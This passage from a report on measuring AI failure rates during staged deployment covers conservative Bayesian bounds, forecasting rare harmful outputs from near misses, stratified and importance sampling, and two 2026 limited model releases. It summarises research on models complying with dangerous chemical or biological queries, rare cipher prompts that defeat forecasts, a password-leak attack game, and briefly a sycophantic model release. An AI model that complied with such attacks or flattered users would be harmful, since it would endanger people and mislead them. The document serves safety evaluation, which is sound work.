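Checking the conversations is the difficult part. Butler and Finelli point out that a tester must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Nobody can read 3 million conversations closely, so developers use automated graders, and any failures the graders miss then affect the calculation.

### Adding evidence from before the stage

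Developers usually have some evidence before testing begins, which may include simulation results, records of earlier products, or separate checks of a safety mechanism. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior based on this evidence, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as test results arrive.

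With few or no failures in the data, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who chooses a prior for mathematical convenience may add assumptions that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at or below our engineering target." Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

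Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior has just two points. Call the engineering target ε, the prior confidence in meeting it θ, and the rate the assessor wants to rule out p, which must be higher than ε. After a clean record, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at the target. It puts the rest just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. The assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p after n clean trials is then

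θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To reach 95 percent confidence, the required number of trials is approximately

n = [ln 19 − ln(θ / (1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

The 19 in the formula is the odds of 95 to 5, which correspond to 95 percent confidence. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues set the target at one hundredth of the human fatality rate. An assessor who is 90 percent confident before road testing that the car meets this target needs 69 million miles without a fatality to conclude that it is at least as safe as human drivers. One who is only 10 percent confident needs 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million. At 50 percent, the formula gives about 273 million, so the rule of three requires about as many miles as a cautious assessor who starts with even odds.

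The same formula applies to an AI pilot. Suppose a developer wants to show that a hazard affects no more than 1 user in 100,000, and has designed the system so that it should affect no more than 1 in 10 million. The rule of three requires 300,000 users without an incident. If the developer starts out 90 percent confident that the system meets its design target, about 75,000 are enough; at 10 percent, about 519,000 are needed. Strong prior evidence therefore cuts the required number of users to a quarter, but a pilot of 10,000 is still too small.

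Under this method, no amount of failure-free testing can support a bound below the engineering target. The assessor did not specify how likely failure rates below the target were, so the worst-case prior gives them no weight.

Much depends on where the 90 percent comes from. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a fairly simple safety system, built without machine learning, that can stop the vehicle. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional means. Chatbots have few comparable safeguards. A developer can verify that a program lacks permission to send money, but the filters that decide whether a reply is dangerous are usually learned models themselves.

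A good record with earlier products is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini treat each use of a development method as an independent trial. If nothing is known beforehand about the method's success rate, then after n successes in n attempts, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer would need eight successful releases in a row to justify a 90 percent expected chance that the next one succeeds. All eight would have to be relevantly similar to the ninth, and somebody would have to know that they had met the target. A release can appear to have gone well and still contain a fault, as did the mildly sycophantic version of GPT-4o that preceded the April 2025 update.

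"Confidence bootstrapping" applies this method to staged deployment. The developer conservatively estimates the chance that the system will get through the next limited period without failure, instead of trying to prove at the start that it will be safe for its whole life. If that chance is high enough, deployment continues, and the new experience supports a later estimate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) attributes this approach to Bishop and colleagues. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case values for this kind of forecast in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

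How quickly such a rollout can grow depends on the prior. Under the complete-ignorance formula, a developer who wants a 95 percent chance of a clean next step can add only about 5 percent to total use so far. A step that multiplies total use by ten has a 10 percent chance of staying clean. Real rollouts often grow about tenfold, so they depend on substantial prior confidence, even if the developer hasn't written it down.

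The method can also carry evidence from one setting to another, though the earlier evidence may raise confidence only slightly. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle moving to an easier setting, where 9 percent of scenarios are adverse instead of 14 percent. With 200 clean scenarios in the new setting and none in the old, conservative confidence is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to only about 89.9 percent, close to a ceiling set by the prior beliefs. Most AI rollouts, unlike this example, move to a harder setting.

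### Forecasting from near misses

The methods above record each trial as a failure or a success, but some successes are closer to failure than others. A language model's output is partly random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request might comply with the same request once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures that haven't happened yet.

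They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, here written p. To compare very small probabilities with large ones, they convert each into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A probability of one in a million has a score of about −2.6, 1 percent scores −1.5, and 50 percent scores 0.4. A higher score means the query is more likely to cause a failure.

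The method then looks at how quickly high scores become rare. Let S be the proportion of queries that exceed a given score. A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, applies to many kinds of data: far enough into the upper tail, log S falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative. Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Its S is 1/n, so −log n = a × Q(n) + b, and therefore

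Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

This gives a forecast for a deployment of n queries, even if n is much larger than the test.

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and on the fitted line one prompt in 100 exceeds a score of −2.0 and one in 1,000 exceeds −1.5. Here a is about −4.6 and b about −13.8, so every tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.5 to the highest expected score, which gives a forecast of −0.5 for 100,000 prompts. As probabilities, these scores mean that the worst prompt in the test had roughly a 1 percent chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 100,000 should have about a 19 percent chance. The developer may therefore have seen no failures in the test and still have good reason to expect them at release.

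Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each and measured the probability that several Claude models would give a specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

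Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The method therefore usually errs on the side of caution, but a developer who uses it for a single release can't tell whether that forecast is one of the bad ones.

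Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled many full replies to each query and checked them for an essential keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would have more than a 50 percent chance of success.

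The method also estimates the chance that at least one reply in the whole deployment contains the behaviour. That chance can be high even when no query is especially dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent.

The method is appealing for a staged rollout because it uses information from near misses, which a count of failures leaves out. But the developer has to define the behaviour in advance and be able to measure its probability, so the method is unsuitable for unknown kinds of failure. Jones and colleagues evaluated it on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Their test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it.

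### How a rare kind of input defeats the line

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and tested eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

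This doesn't contradict the 86 percent result, because the conditions were much harder. The sample size was 44 instead of 900, and the table of errors uses the worst deployment size for each model. In a separate analysis with larger samples, most of the scores Schwarzer and Niekum computed on WildChat instead gave forecasts that were too high on average. For one offensive-word score, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. So a developer can't correct the method by always adding the same safety margin.

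Some of the error is noise from having only a few top scores, and some comes from tails that curve instead of following a straight line. The most dangerous error comes from rare kinds of input missing from the sample.

Suppose one prompt in 20,000 in the invented example uses an unusual cipher, and the model complies with such prompts 95 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95 percent chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the line describes ordinary prompts correctly. But a deployment of 100,000 prompts will contain about five cipher prompts, and the highest probability will be 95 percent instead of the forecast 19 percent.

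The original data wouldn't reveal the mistake. The ten points may lie neatly on the line, and fitting a better curve to them wouldn't help. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's behaviour on common inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can predict its behaviour on the rare ones. The rare inputs are the missing stratum from the earlier arithmetic, except that here they can be missing by chance even from a representative sample.

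A sample can resemble the deployment overall and still miss its rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of scores can be almost identical by standard measures of similarity while their extremes differ by any amount. A kind of input that makes up two cases in N barely affects the overall comparison but can determine the worst result among N. The developer has to look for such inputs deliberately, for example through importance sampling, which oversamples risky inputs and then corrects for the oversampling.

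### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small test group and a large group that represents deployment. They fit the line to the small group, measure how far its forecast is from the highest scores in the large group, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

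A model could become easier to forecast by becoming uniformly dangerous. In one experiment with no safeguard against this, the average squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11 percent to more than 50 percent. To prevent this, the main version of the method uses each score to adjust the model only when doing so would lower that score.

The researchers tested it on a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. About 0.3 percent of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test group of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment group of 891 usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and a correction applied to the forecast each reduced it by less than a factor of 6. Both kinds of training made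 leaks far less likely, by about the same amount.

Making this work on real prompts was harder. In the first runs on WildChat, the forecasts improved but the models stopped giving usable replies, and most of the inspected replies consisted of asterisks. The researchers don't count those runs as evidence for the method. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The models still answered ordinary questions normally.

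Training against a score can also leave a problem that the score no longer detects. A model that learns not to reveal the password in its first word might reveal it in its tenth. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum generated 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version in none.

None of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models are likely to have. More fundamentally, training needs a large collection of inputs that already includes the rare kinds. The researchers tested the method on new passwords and new prompts, but only of kinds included in training. If a developer has never seen a cipher prompt, this training gives no assurance about how the model will respond to the first one.

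## How should the users and uses in a stage be chosen?

A stage can by chance miss a kind of prompt that makes up one request in 20,000, but other gaps are easier to foresee. If a developer invites only programmers, the stage will include hardly any teenagers, and inviting ten times as many programmers won't fix that. In a stratified design, the developer prevents such gaps by deciding before recruitment begins which users and uses the stage must include.

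Much of the theory comes from trials of school programmes and public policies. Researchers in those fields usually work with whichever schools or towns agree to take part, then argue that the results hold in "similar" places. Tipton (2014), in *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis*, instead recommends listing the whole target population first, then selecting a sample that resembles it. Researchers rarely choose sites at random. Tipton cites a review that found they did so in only 7 of 273 social experiments.

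### From the target population to the sample

For an AI system, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Define the target population, including the countries, languages, product features and period of use that the claim will cover.
2. Divide it into strata by whatever is likely to change the failure rate.
3. Estimate each stratum's share of the target population.
4. Set a minimum number of participants for each stratum.
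5. Recruit until every stratum has reached its minimum.
6. Report each stratum's results separately, and list any stratum that has no data.
7. Reweight the results to the target population's proportions to get an overall rate.

Choosing the strata takes the most judgement. Age and expertise affect whether a user will catch a mistake, and language may matter if the developer did most of its safety training in English. Someone in a mental health crisis may act on a reply that another user would ignore. The type of task, the length of use and the tools connected to the system can also change the failure rate.

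Tipton (2020) warns that researchers can't know in advance which features will matter. Tipton advises considering demographics, how people carry out the programme, and anything related to the outcome, and using features for which data exist across the whole population.

Seven features with only three categories each produce 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and putting 150 people in each would take about 328,000 participants. Tipton's 2014 method uses cluster analysis, which automatically groups similar cases, to reduce these combinations to a manageable number of strata. It then ranks the candidates within each stratum by how typical they are, and recruiters work down the list as candidates decline. Tipton applied the method to an experiment that other researchers had already completed. Even with many refusals, the new samples resembled the population more closely than the original sample did on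 most features, and they covered more parts of the population.

A sample can match the population's averages and still give the wrong failure rate. Suppose sessions average 20 minutes both in a stage and among the public. Every session in the stage lasts 20 minutes, but 80 percent of public sessions last 10 minutes and 20 percent last an hour. If the failure rate is proportional to the square of session length, it will be twice as high among the public as in the stage. Tipton therefore recommends matching the spread of each feature as well as its average.

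The rule of three gives a minimum size for each stratum. The developer needs about 150 people from a stratum to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that affects 2 percent of that stratum, and about 1,000 if the failure affects 0.3 percent.

### A pilot full of enthusiasts

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 10,000 people before releasing it to a million. A failure here means that a user receives at least one seriously harmful answer during the first month.

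| Stratum | Users who encounter a failure | Share of pilot | Share of public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 0.1% | 80% | 20% |
| General users | 0.3% | 20% | 70% |
| Vulnerable users | 2% | 0% | 10% |

The raw failure rate in the pilot is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 0.14%. The true rate among the public is 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.43%, about three times as high.

Enthusiasts and general users together make up 90 percent of the public, so reweighting gives them weights of 20/90 and 70/90, for a failure rate of about 0.26 percent. For a million users, the developer would expect 1,400 failures from the raw rate and about 2,600 from the reweighted one, but there would be 4,300. Vulnerable users would suffer 2,000 of them, nearly half, although they are only a tenth of the public.

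The reweighted figure is a correct estimate for the 90 percent of the public that the pilot covers. The mistake is to apply it to everybody, which amounts to assuming that vulnerable users encounter failures as often as the average of the other two groups. It would be better to leave the unknown rate in the formula:

overall rate = 0.23% + 10% × (rate among vulnerable users)

If the developer can justify an upper limit of 5% on the rate among vulnerable users, the overall rate is at most 0.73%. Without that limit, it could be as high as 10.23%.

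Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. The pilot has only 2,000 general users, about six of whom will encounter a failure, and those six cases largely determine the reweighted estimate. The number of failures could easily have been three or ten by chance. Although the pilot had 10,000 participants, the estimate is about as precise as one from 2,800 participants with the right mix of enthusiasts and general users.

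If the developer recruited 10,000 people in the same proportions as the public, it could expect 2 failures among 2,000 enthusiasts, 21 among 7,000 general users and 20 among 1,000 vulnerable users. The raw failure rate would be right on average without reweighting, and the 20 failures among vulnerable users would be hard to overlook.

The shares and the rates must use the same unit. Enthusiasts are 20 percent of the public here, but if each has five times as many conversations as anyone else, they account for 56 percent of conversations. A developer that measures failures per conversation would have to use the 56 percent figure.

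### When results carry over

Stuart, Cole and colleagues (2010), in *The use of propensity scores to assess the generalizability of results*, set out the conditions under which a trial's results hold for a larger population. Let S = 1 mean that a person is in the stage, and let X be the features that define the strata. One condition is coverage:

0 < P(S = 1 | X) < 1 for all X

Every combination of user features found in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the stage. The pilot of enthusiasts breaks this condition because vulnerable users had no chance of taking part.

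The stage must also resemble the public within each stratum. If Y is the outcome a person would have when using the system, the condition is

S ⊥ Y | X

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among people with the same features, those in the stage must be no more or less prone to failures than those outside it. Suppose the developer fills the empty stratum by recruiting 1,000 vulnerable users through support groups. These people have others to talk to, so only 0.5 percent of them encounter a failure. Every row of the table now contains a number, but the overall estimate is 0.28%, hardly better than before.

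Stuart and colleagues consider this condition the hardest to meet, because the researcher must have measured everything that affects both participation and the outcome. They tested how well weighting worked in a trial of a behaviour programme at 37 elementary schools in Maryland, all of which had volunteered. They used features such as size, test scores and poverty to estimate each school's propensity score, which is its chance of being in the trial. The average propensity scores of the volunteers and of 680 other schools differed by 0.73 standard deviations. Statisticians often treat 0.25 as a large difference, and only 3 of 1,000 random samples of 37 schools differed as much as the volunteers.

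The researchers then weighted each school by the inverse of its propensity score, so that a school with a one-in-ten chance of taking part counted as ten schools. They compared the weighted control schools, which had not received the programme, with schools across the state. The weighted results closely followed the state's for third-grade mathematics, third-grade reading and suspensions, but differed substantially for fifth-grade test scores. This may be because the schools that volunteered had more discipline problems, which tend to appear in the later elementary years. The researchers had no measure of those problems for the rest of the state.

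An AI developer could run the same test by leaving some participants in the stage on the old version. The developer already has records of how that version performs with the public, so it can check whether these participants' reweighted failure rate matches the public's. A mismatch would mean that the strata leave out something important. A match would be only limited reassurance, because weights can work for one outcome and fail for another, as the fifth-grade scores showed. Weights that correctly predict how often users receive a wrong date might not predict how often they become emotionally dependent.

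### Ten early sites and 101 later ones

Trials of letters about electricity use give an unusually clear measure of how far early adopters can mislead. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied a programme in which the company Opower mailed households a comparison of their electricity use with their neighbours', along with energy-saving advice. By February 2013, utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

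Allcott used detailed data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101. This should have been fairly easy, because the samples were large, the sites were spread across the country, and the letters varied little from place to place. Households at the first ten sites had cut their electricity use by about 1.7 percent. Reweighting them to resemble the later sites gave a prediction of 1.67 percent, and a linear model gave 1.92 percent. The actual average was 1.26 percent. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

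The linear model's adjustment moved the prediction in the wrong direction. Homes with electric heating saved more, and the later sites had more of these homes, so the model predicted larger savings there. Its predictions for individual sites did not correlate with the actual results.

Some of the reasons were visible only in data about the utilities. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme early, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also began with heavy users of electricity, who had more to save. On average, each new group of customers a utility added saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before. The utility characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline between earlier and later sites.

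When sites were added in the order they joined, their average remained less accurate than an average of the same number of randomly chosen sites until nearly all 111 were included. Correcting the average for the utilities' characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. An AI developer that adds business customers one at a time could have the same problem, because ten successful pilots may all be at companies that were unusually ready for the product.

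Allcott's result concerns one programme and a benefit rather than a harm, and selection can also make early results too pessimistic. Allcott also describes a medical case more relevant to safety. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons and institutions with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials found it fairly effective. A study of a broader set of hospitals then found significantly higher death rates at those outside the trials. Similarly, a company that volunteers to pilot an AI system may have staff who can supervise it, while later customers may leave it running unsupervised.

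Comparing two versions of a system requires slightly weaker assumptions than estimating a failure rate. In Allcott's formulation, only the difference between the two treatments has to carry over to comparable people outside the trial. An A/B test can therefore correctly show that a new version is worse even if its estimates of both failure rates are wrong. But the Opower trials made this kind of comparison, and the difference still didn't carry over.

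### Volunteers and random invitations

People who volunteer to try a new assistant are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than the public and better at using it. They may also forgive more mistakes. Inviting a random sample of existing users gives less enthusiastic people a chance to take part, but they can decline. If only 10 percent accept, the participants are still self-selected, although the developer can compare them with the invited users who didn't accept.

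Allcott suggests trying harder to recruit reluctant partners. A developer could send reminders and offer payment, then check whether people who needed persuading encountered more failures than those who accepted immediately. If they did, people who never accepted would probably encounter even more. This test is rough, but it uses information the developer would have anyway.

Another option is to switch randomly chosen users to the new version without asking for volunteers. Opower's trials worked this way within each site, and only about 0.6 percent of households receiving the letters opted out in the first year. There was therefore almost no self-selection among households, and the remaining bias came from which utilities and neighbourhoods had been chosen. For AI systems, this approach suits modest changes that the developer can quickly reverse. It is harder to justify for a system that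 might do serious harm, since the participants haven't agreed to the extra risk.

Neither kind of random selection reaches people who aren't users yet. A launch that adds the assistant to a popular messaging app may bring in millions of people who weren't on the developer's list. To include them, the developer would have to recruit people who aren't its customers, for example through a survey company.

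### Strata that the developer can't see

A developer usually knows which language a person writes in and how long each session lasts. It may not know the person's age or whether they are ill or in distress. To infer these things, it would have to examine conversations that many users consider private.

The developer can reduce the problem by treating what it needs to know about participants and the public separately. Participants can agree to answer questions about themselves. For the public, the developer may need only summary statistics, such as the percentage of users under 18, which an anonymous survey could estimate. Allcott made the Opower predictions using only average characteristics for the later sites, and Stuart and colleagues mention a weighting method that needs only summary statistics about the population. However, summary statistics may leave out how characteristics overlap.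 They may show how many users are teenagers and how many users talk to the assistant after midnight, but not how many teenagers do so.

Participants may also conceal which group they belong to. Suppose half of the vulnerable users in the well-proportioned pilot don't disclose their situation, so the developer counts them as general users. The overall rate is still 0.43%, because the sample is the same. But the rate for "general users" rises from 0.3% to 0.41%, and vulnerable users appear to be only 5% of the public. If the developer then reweights with an anonymous survey that correctly puts vulnerable users at 10%, the estimate rises to 0.51%, because the calculation counts the undisclosed users' failures twice, once in the general rate and again in the larger weight for vulnerable users.

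Defining some strata by conversation instead of by person avoids part of this difficulty. An automated classifier can count conversations about self-harm without a record of who had them. The developer will learn how the system handles the subject, but it won't know whether forty of those conversations came from one person or from forty.

### Minors and people in crisis

Developers have good reasons to keep children and people in crisis out of early stages. A fourteen-year-old can't consent to a risky trial as an adult can, and someone who is suicidal is badly placed to weigh the dangers of an untested chatbot. But leaving these people out of a stage protects them only if the developer also keeps them out at full release. In the example above, a pilot with 1,000 vulnerable users would lead to about 20 failures while the developer was watching. If the pilot excluded them, there would be about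 2,000 failures after release, without any warning from the pilot.

The developer could instead limit its claim. Stuart and colleagues advise researchers to remove from the target population anyone who would never receive the programme. For an adults-only product, that would mean removing children, if the age check works. Teenagers who can get in by entering a false date of birth belong to the target population, even though the terms of service exclude them.

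If the developer intends to serve these groups, it can increase their exposure gradually. Clinicians could first write or act out conversations, which puts no vulnerable person at risk. Adults who have recovered from a crisis could try the system next, followed by a small number of current patients with a therapist present. A trial with minors would need a parent's permission and the child's agreement. If a trial with the minimum of 150 vulnerable participants ran to the end, about three people would encounter a failure. The developer could reduce that number by stopping at the first serious case.

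These precautions make the trial less like public use. An actor isn't in distress, and a therapist may prevent harm that would occur if the patient were alone at night. The developer should therefore count every dangerous reply as a failure, even if the therapist corrected it before anyone was hurt. Even a trial without dangerous replies would be better evidence about patients with a therapist beside them than about patients at home.

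Participants in such a trial take a risk mainly for the benefit of later users. That risk is easier to justify if the system will reach people like them anyway, because the alternative is to expose many more of them without close supervision. If the developer can effectively keep this group from using the system, it has less reason to expose even 150 people before it has better evidence.

### Two releases to trusted users in 2026

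In 2026, two developers began releases with groups chosen for trust or security instead of resemblance to the public. One was OpenAI. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 26 June the company limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the US government, which OpenAI didn't name. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) traces the government's request to conversations with two White House offices concerned with cybersecurity and technology policy. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default and that it expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

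Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and first offered it to organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of such defenders. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the defenders were to receive a version without the guardrails that restrict help with hacking. Google planned to offer the model next to paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers, who are also a selected group.

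Such groups can provide good evidence about what a model can do when skilled people use it. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed. Use without guardrails can also show how much the model might help an attacker who got past them. For hacking, expert use of an unrestricted model tests capability harder than most public use would.

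The same group can't show how often the public version's guardrails would fail. Defenders have no reason to get around restrictions that their version lacks, and they won't notice if those restrictions would block a harmless request. Google also had evidence from red teams that had tested the safeguards and from early testers, whose feedback it was using to adjust the guardrails. But it would learn little from either source about a parent asking whether a baby's fever is dangerous. The results can't be reweighted to represent the public, because a group of security teams leaves most of the public's strata empty.

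The number of customers matters as well. If a failure depends on how an organisation sets up the model, OpenAI's sample is only 20, however many conversations those organisations had. Even if OpenAI had chosen them at random, finding no failures among them would still be consistent with the failure occurring at up to 14 percent of organisations. OpenAI acknowledged that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and 20 customers can try only a few of those combinations.

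Argon's limited stage was also short. Google opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on 13 October, 13 days after the announcement (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), so nobody in the first group could have been using it for a month by then. It also became available in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search (Moon, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*).

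Neither company appears to have published failure rates for both its limited group and wider use, so outsiders can't tell how well either stage predicted what followed. Argon's quick expansion suggests that Google was satisfied with what it had seen, but doesn't show whether the model then behaved as expected. To check that, outsiders would need to compare how often the guardrails wrongly refused or wrongly complied in the weeks after 13 October with the rates Google had forecast.

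## What is gained by oversampling risky users and uses?

Most conversations in a representative sample are of kinds that rarely go wrong. If one conversation in a hundred touches on a risky subject such as self-harm or medication, a reviewer who reads 10,000 random conversations will see only about 100 of those. An enriched cohort contains many more. The developer knows how strongly it favoured each kind of conversation, so it can correct for this when estimating the overall failure rate.

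### The correction

Statisticians call this method importance sampling. Let p(x) be the share of conversations of kind x in the target population and q(x) their share in the sample. For each of the n conversations, a reviewer records y = 1 for a failure and y = 0 otherwise. Then

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

If a kind of conversation is ten times as common in the sample as among the public, each one counts one tenth as much. This weighting cancels the oversampling, so the estimate is right on average whatever sampling shares the developer picks, provided the share q is above zero for every kind of conversation that can fail.

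For example, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on instructions for AI agents, took half of its sample from each of two online marketplaces, though one held 64.4 percent of the add-ons and the other 35.6 percent. It therefore weighted items from the larger marketplace by 0.644/0.5 = 1.29 and items from the smaller one by 0.71.

A developer can oversample risky users when admitting people to a stage, or risky conversations when choosing which ones to review. Admitting a larger share of vulnerable people exposes more of them to harm. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately inducing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. Reviewing more of the past risky conversations adds no exposure, so it is the better choice whenever the stage has produced enough of them.

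### What 10,000 reviews can show

Suppose a stage has produced a million conversations and the developer can afford to review 10,000. Risky contexts make up 1 percent of traffic and fail 1 percent of the time. Everything else fails 0.001 percent of the time. The true failure rate is

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.001% ≈ 0.011%, or 1.1 in 10,000

| | Random sample | Half from risky contexts |
|---|---|---|
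| Risky conversations reviewed | 100 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures among them | 1 | 50 |
| Ordinary conversations reviewed | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures among them | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Standard error of the overall rate, per 10,000 | 1.05 | 0.46 |

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth due to chance. For a sample divided into strata, its square is the sum over strata of

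(share of traffic)² × rate × (1 − rate) / (number reviewed)

A random sample would need about 51,000 conversations to be as precise as this enriched sample of 10,000. Precision improves even more within the risky stratum. The 95 percent confidence interval for that stratum's failure rate is about 0.7 to 1.3 percent with 50 failures in 5,000 conversations, compared with about 0.03 to 5.4 percent with one failure in 100.

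The sample now provides less evidence about ordinary conversations. Each has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, against 0.02 for a risky one, so a single ordinary failure counts as much as 99 risky ones and would raise a typical estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. There is a 95 percent chance that the 5,000 ordinary conversations contain no failures. If they contain none, the rule of three implies that the failure rate in ordinary use could still be up to 6 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 if the developer had reviewed 9,900 ordinary ones and found no failures. Enrichment has improved the overall estimate but raised the upper limit on ordinary failures, which a safety case may depend on.

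The gain also depends on whether the developer has correctly identified where failures occur. If ordinary conversations fail 0.01 percent of the time instead of 0.001 percent, the true rate is 2 in 10,000 and half of all failures lie outside the enriched stratum. The standard error is then 1.41 in 10,000 for both samples, because the precision gained by reviewing more risky conversations is roughly offset by the precision lost by reviewing fewer ordinary ones.

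### How to divide the sample

Half was a round number, not the best one. The standard rule, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's work in 1934, gives each stratum a part of the sample in proportion to its size times its variability:

nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σ WₖSₖ

Here Wₕ is the stratum's share of traffic and Sₕ is the standard deviation of outcomes within it, which equals √(r(1 − r)) for a failure rate r. In the original example, the rule assigns 24 percent of the reviews to risky contexts and lowers the standard error from 0.46 to 0.41. When ordinary conversations fail ten times as often, it assigns them only 9 percent and lowers the standard error from 1.41 to 1.09. Some enrichment helped in that case too, but giving risky contexts half the reviews was far too much.

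An equal split makes more sense if the developer cares about the rare group much more than its share of traffic would suggest. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) finds that an equal split is a better default than proportional sampling when errors in the rare group are weighted more heavily to match its rarity.

The rule requires the failure rates that the stage is supposed to measure. A developer can review a small pilot sample first and use the results to divide the remaining reviews among the strata. The pilot reviews can count towards the final estimate, as *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026) points out in a quantum computing context, although the division then rests on noisy estimates. These estimates will be very noisy when failures are rare. A stratum with no failures in the pilot would appear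 to have no variability, and the rule would assign it no further reviews, so every stratum needs a minimum number.

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples each item in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score from an automated model, then corrects for the uneven sampling. In three policy areas, the proportion of violations in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as with sampling by views alone. The company keeps the violation rates themselves confidential.

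In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues also tested how strongly sampling should favour high scores. Using the unmodified score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent, and squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15 percent. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

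A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When the researchers severely degraded the score in the simulation, the interval widened by 63 percent while the average error stayed below 0.3 percent. In the invented example, if the classifier that picks out risky conversations misses one in five, the missed ones fall in the ordinary stratum and get its larger weight. The estimate is still right on average, but its standard error rises from 0.46 to 0.78.

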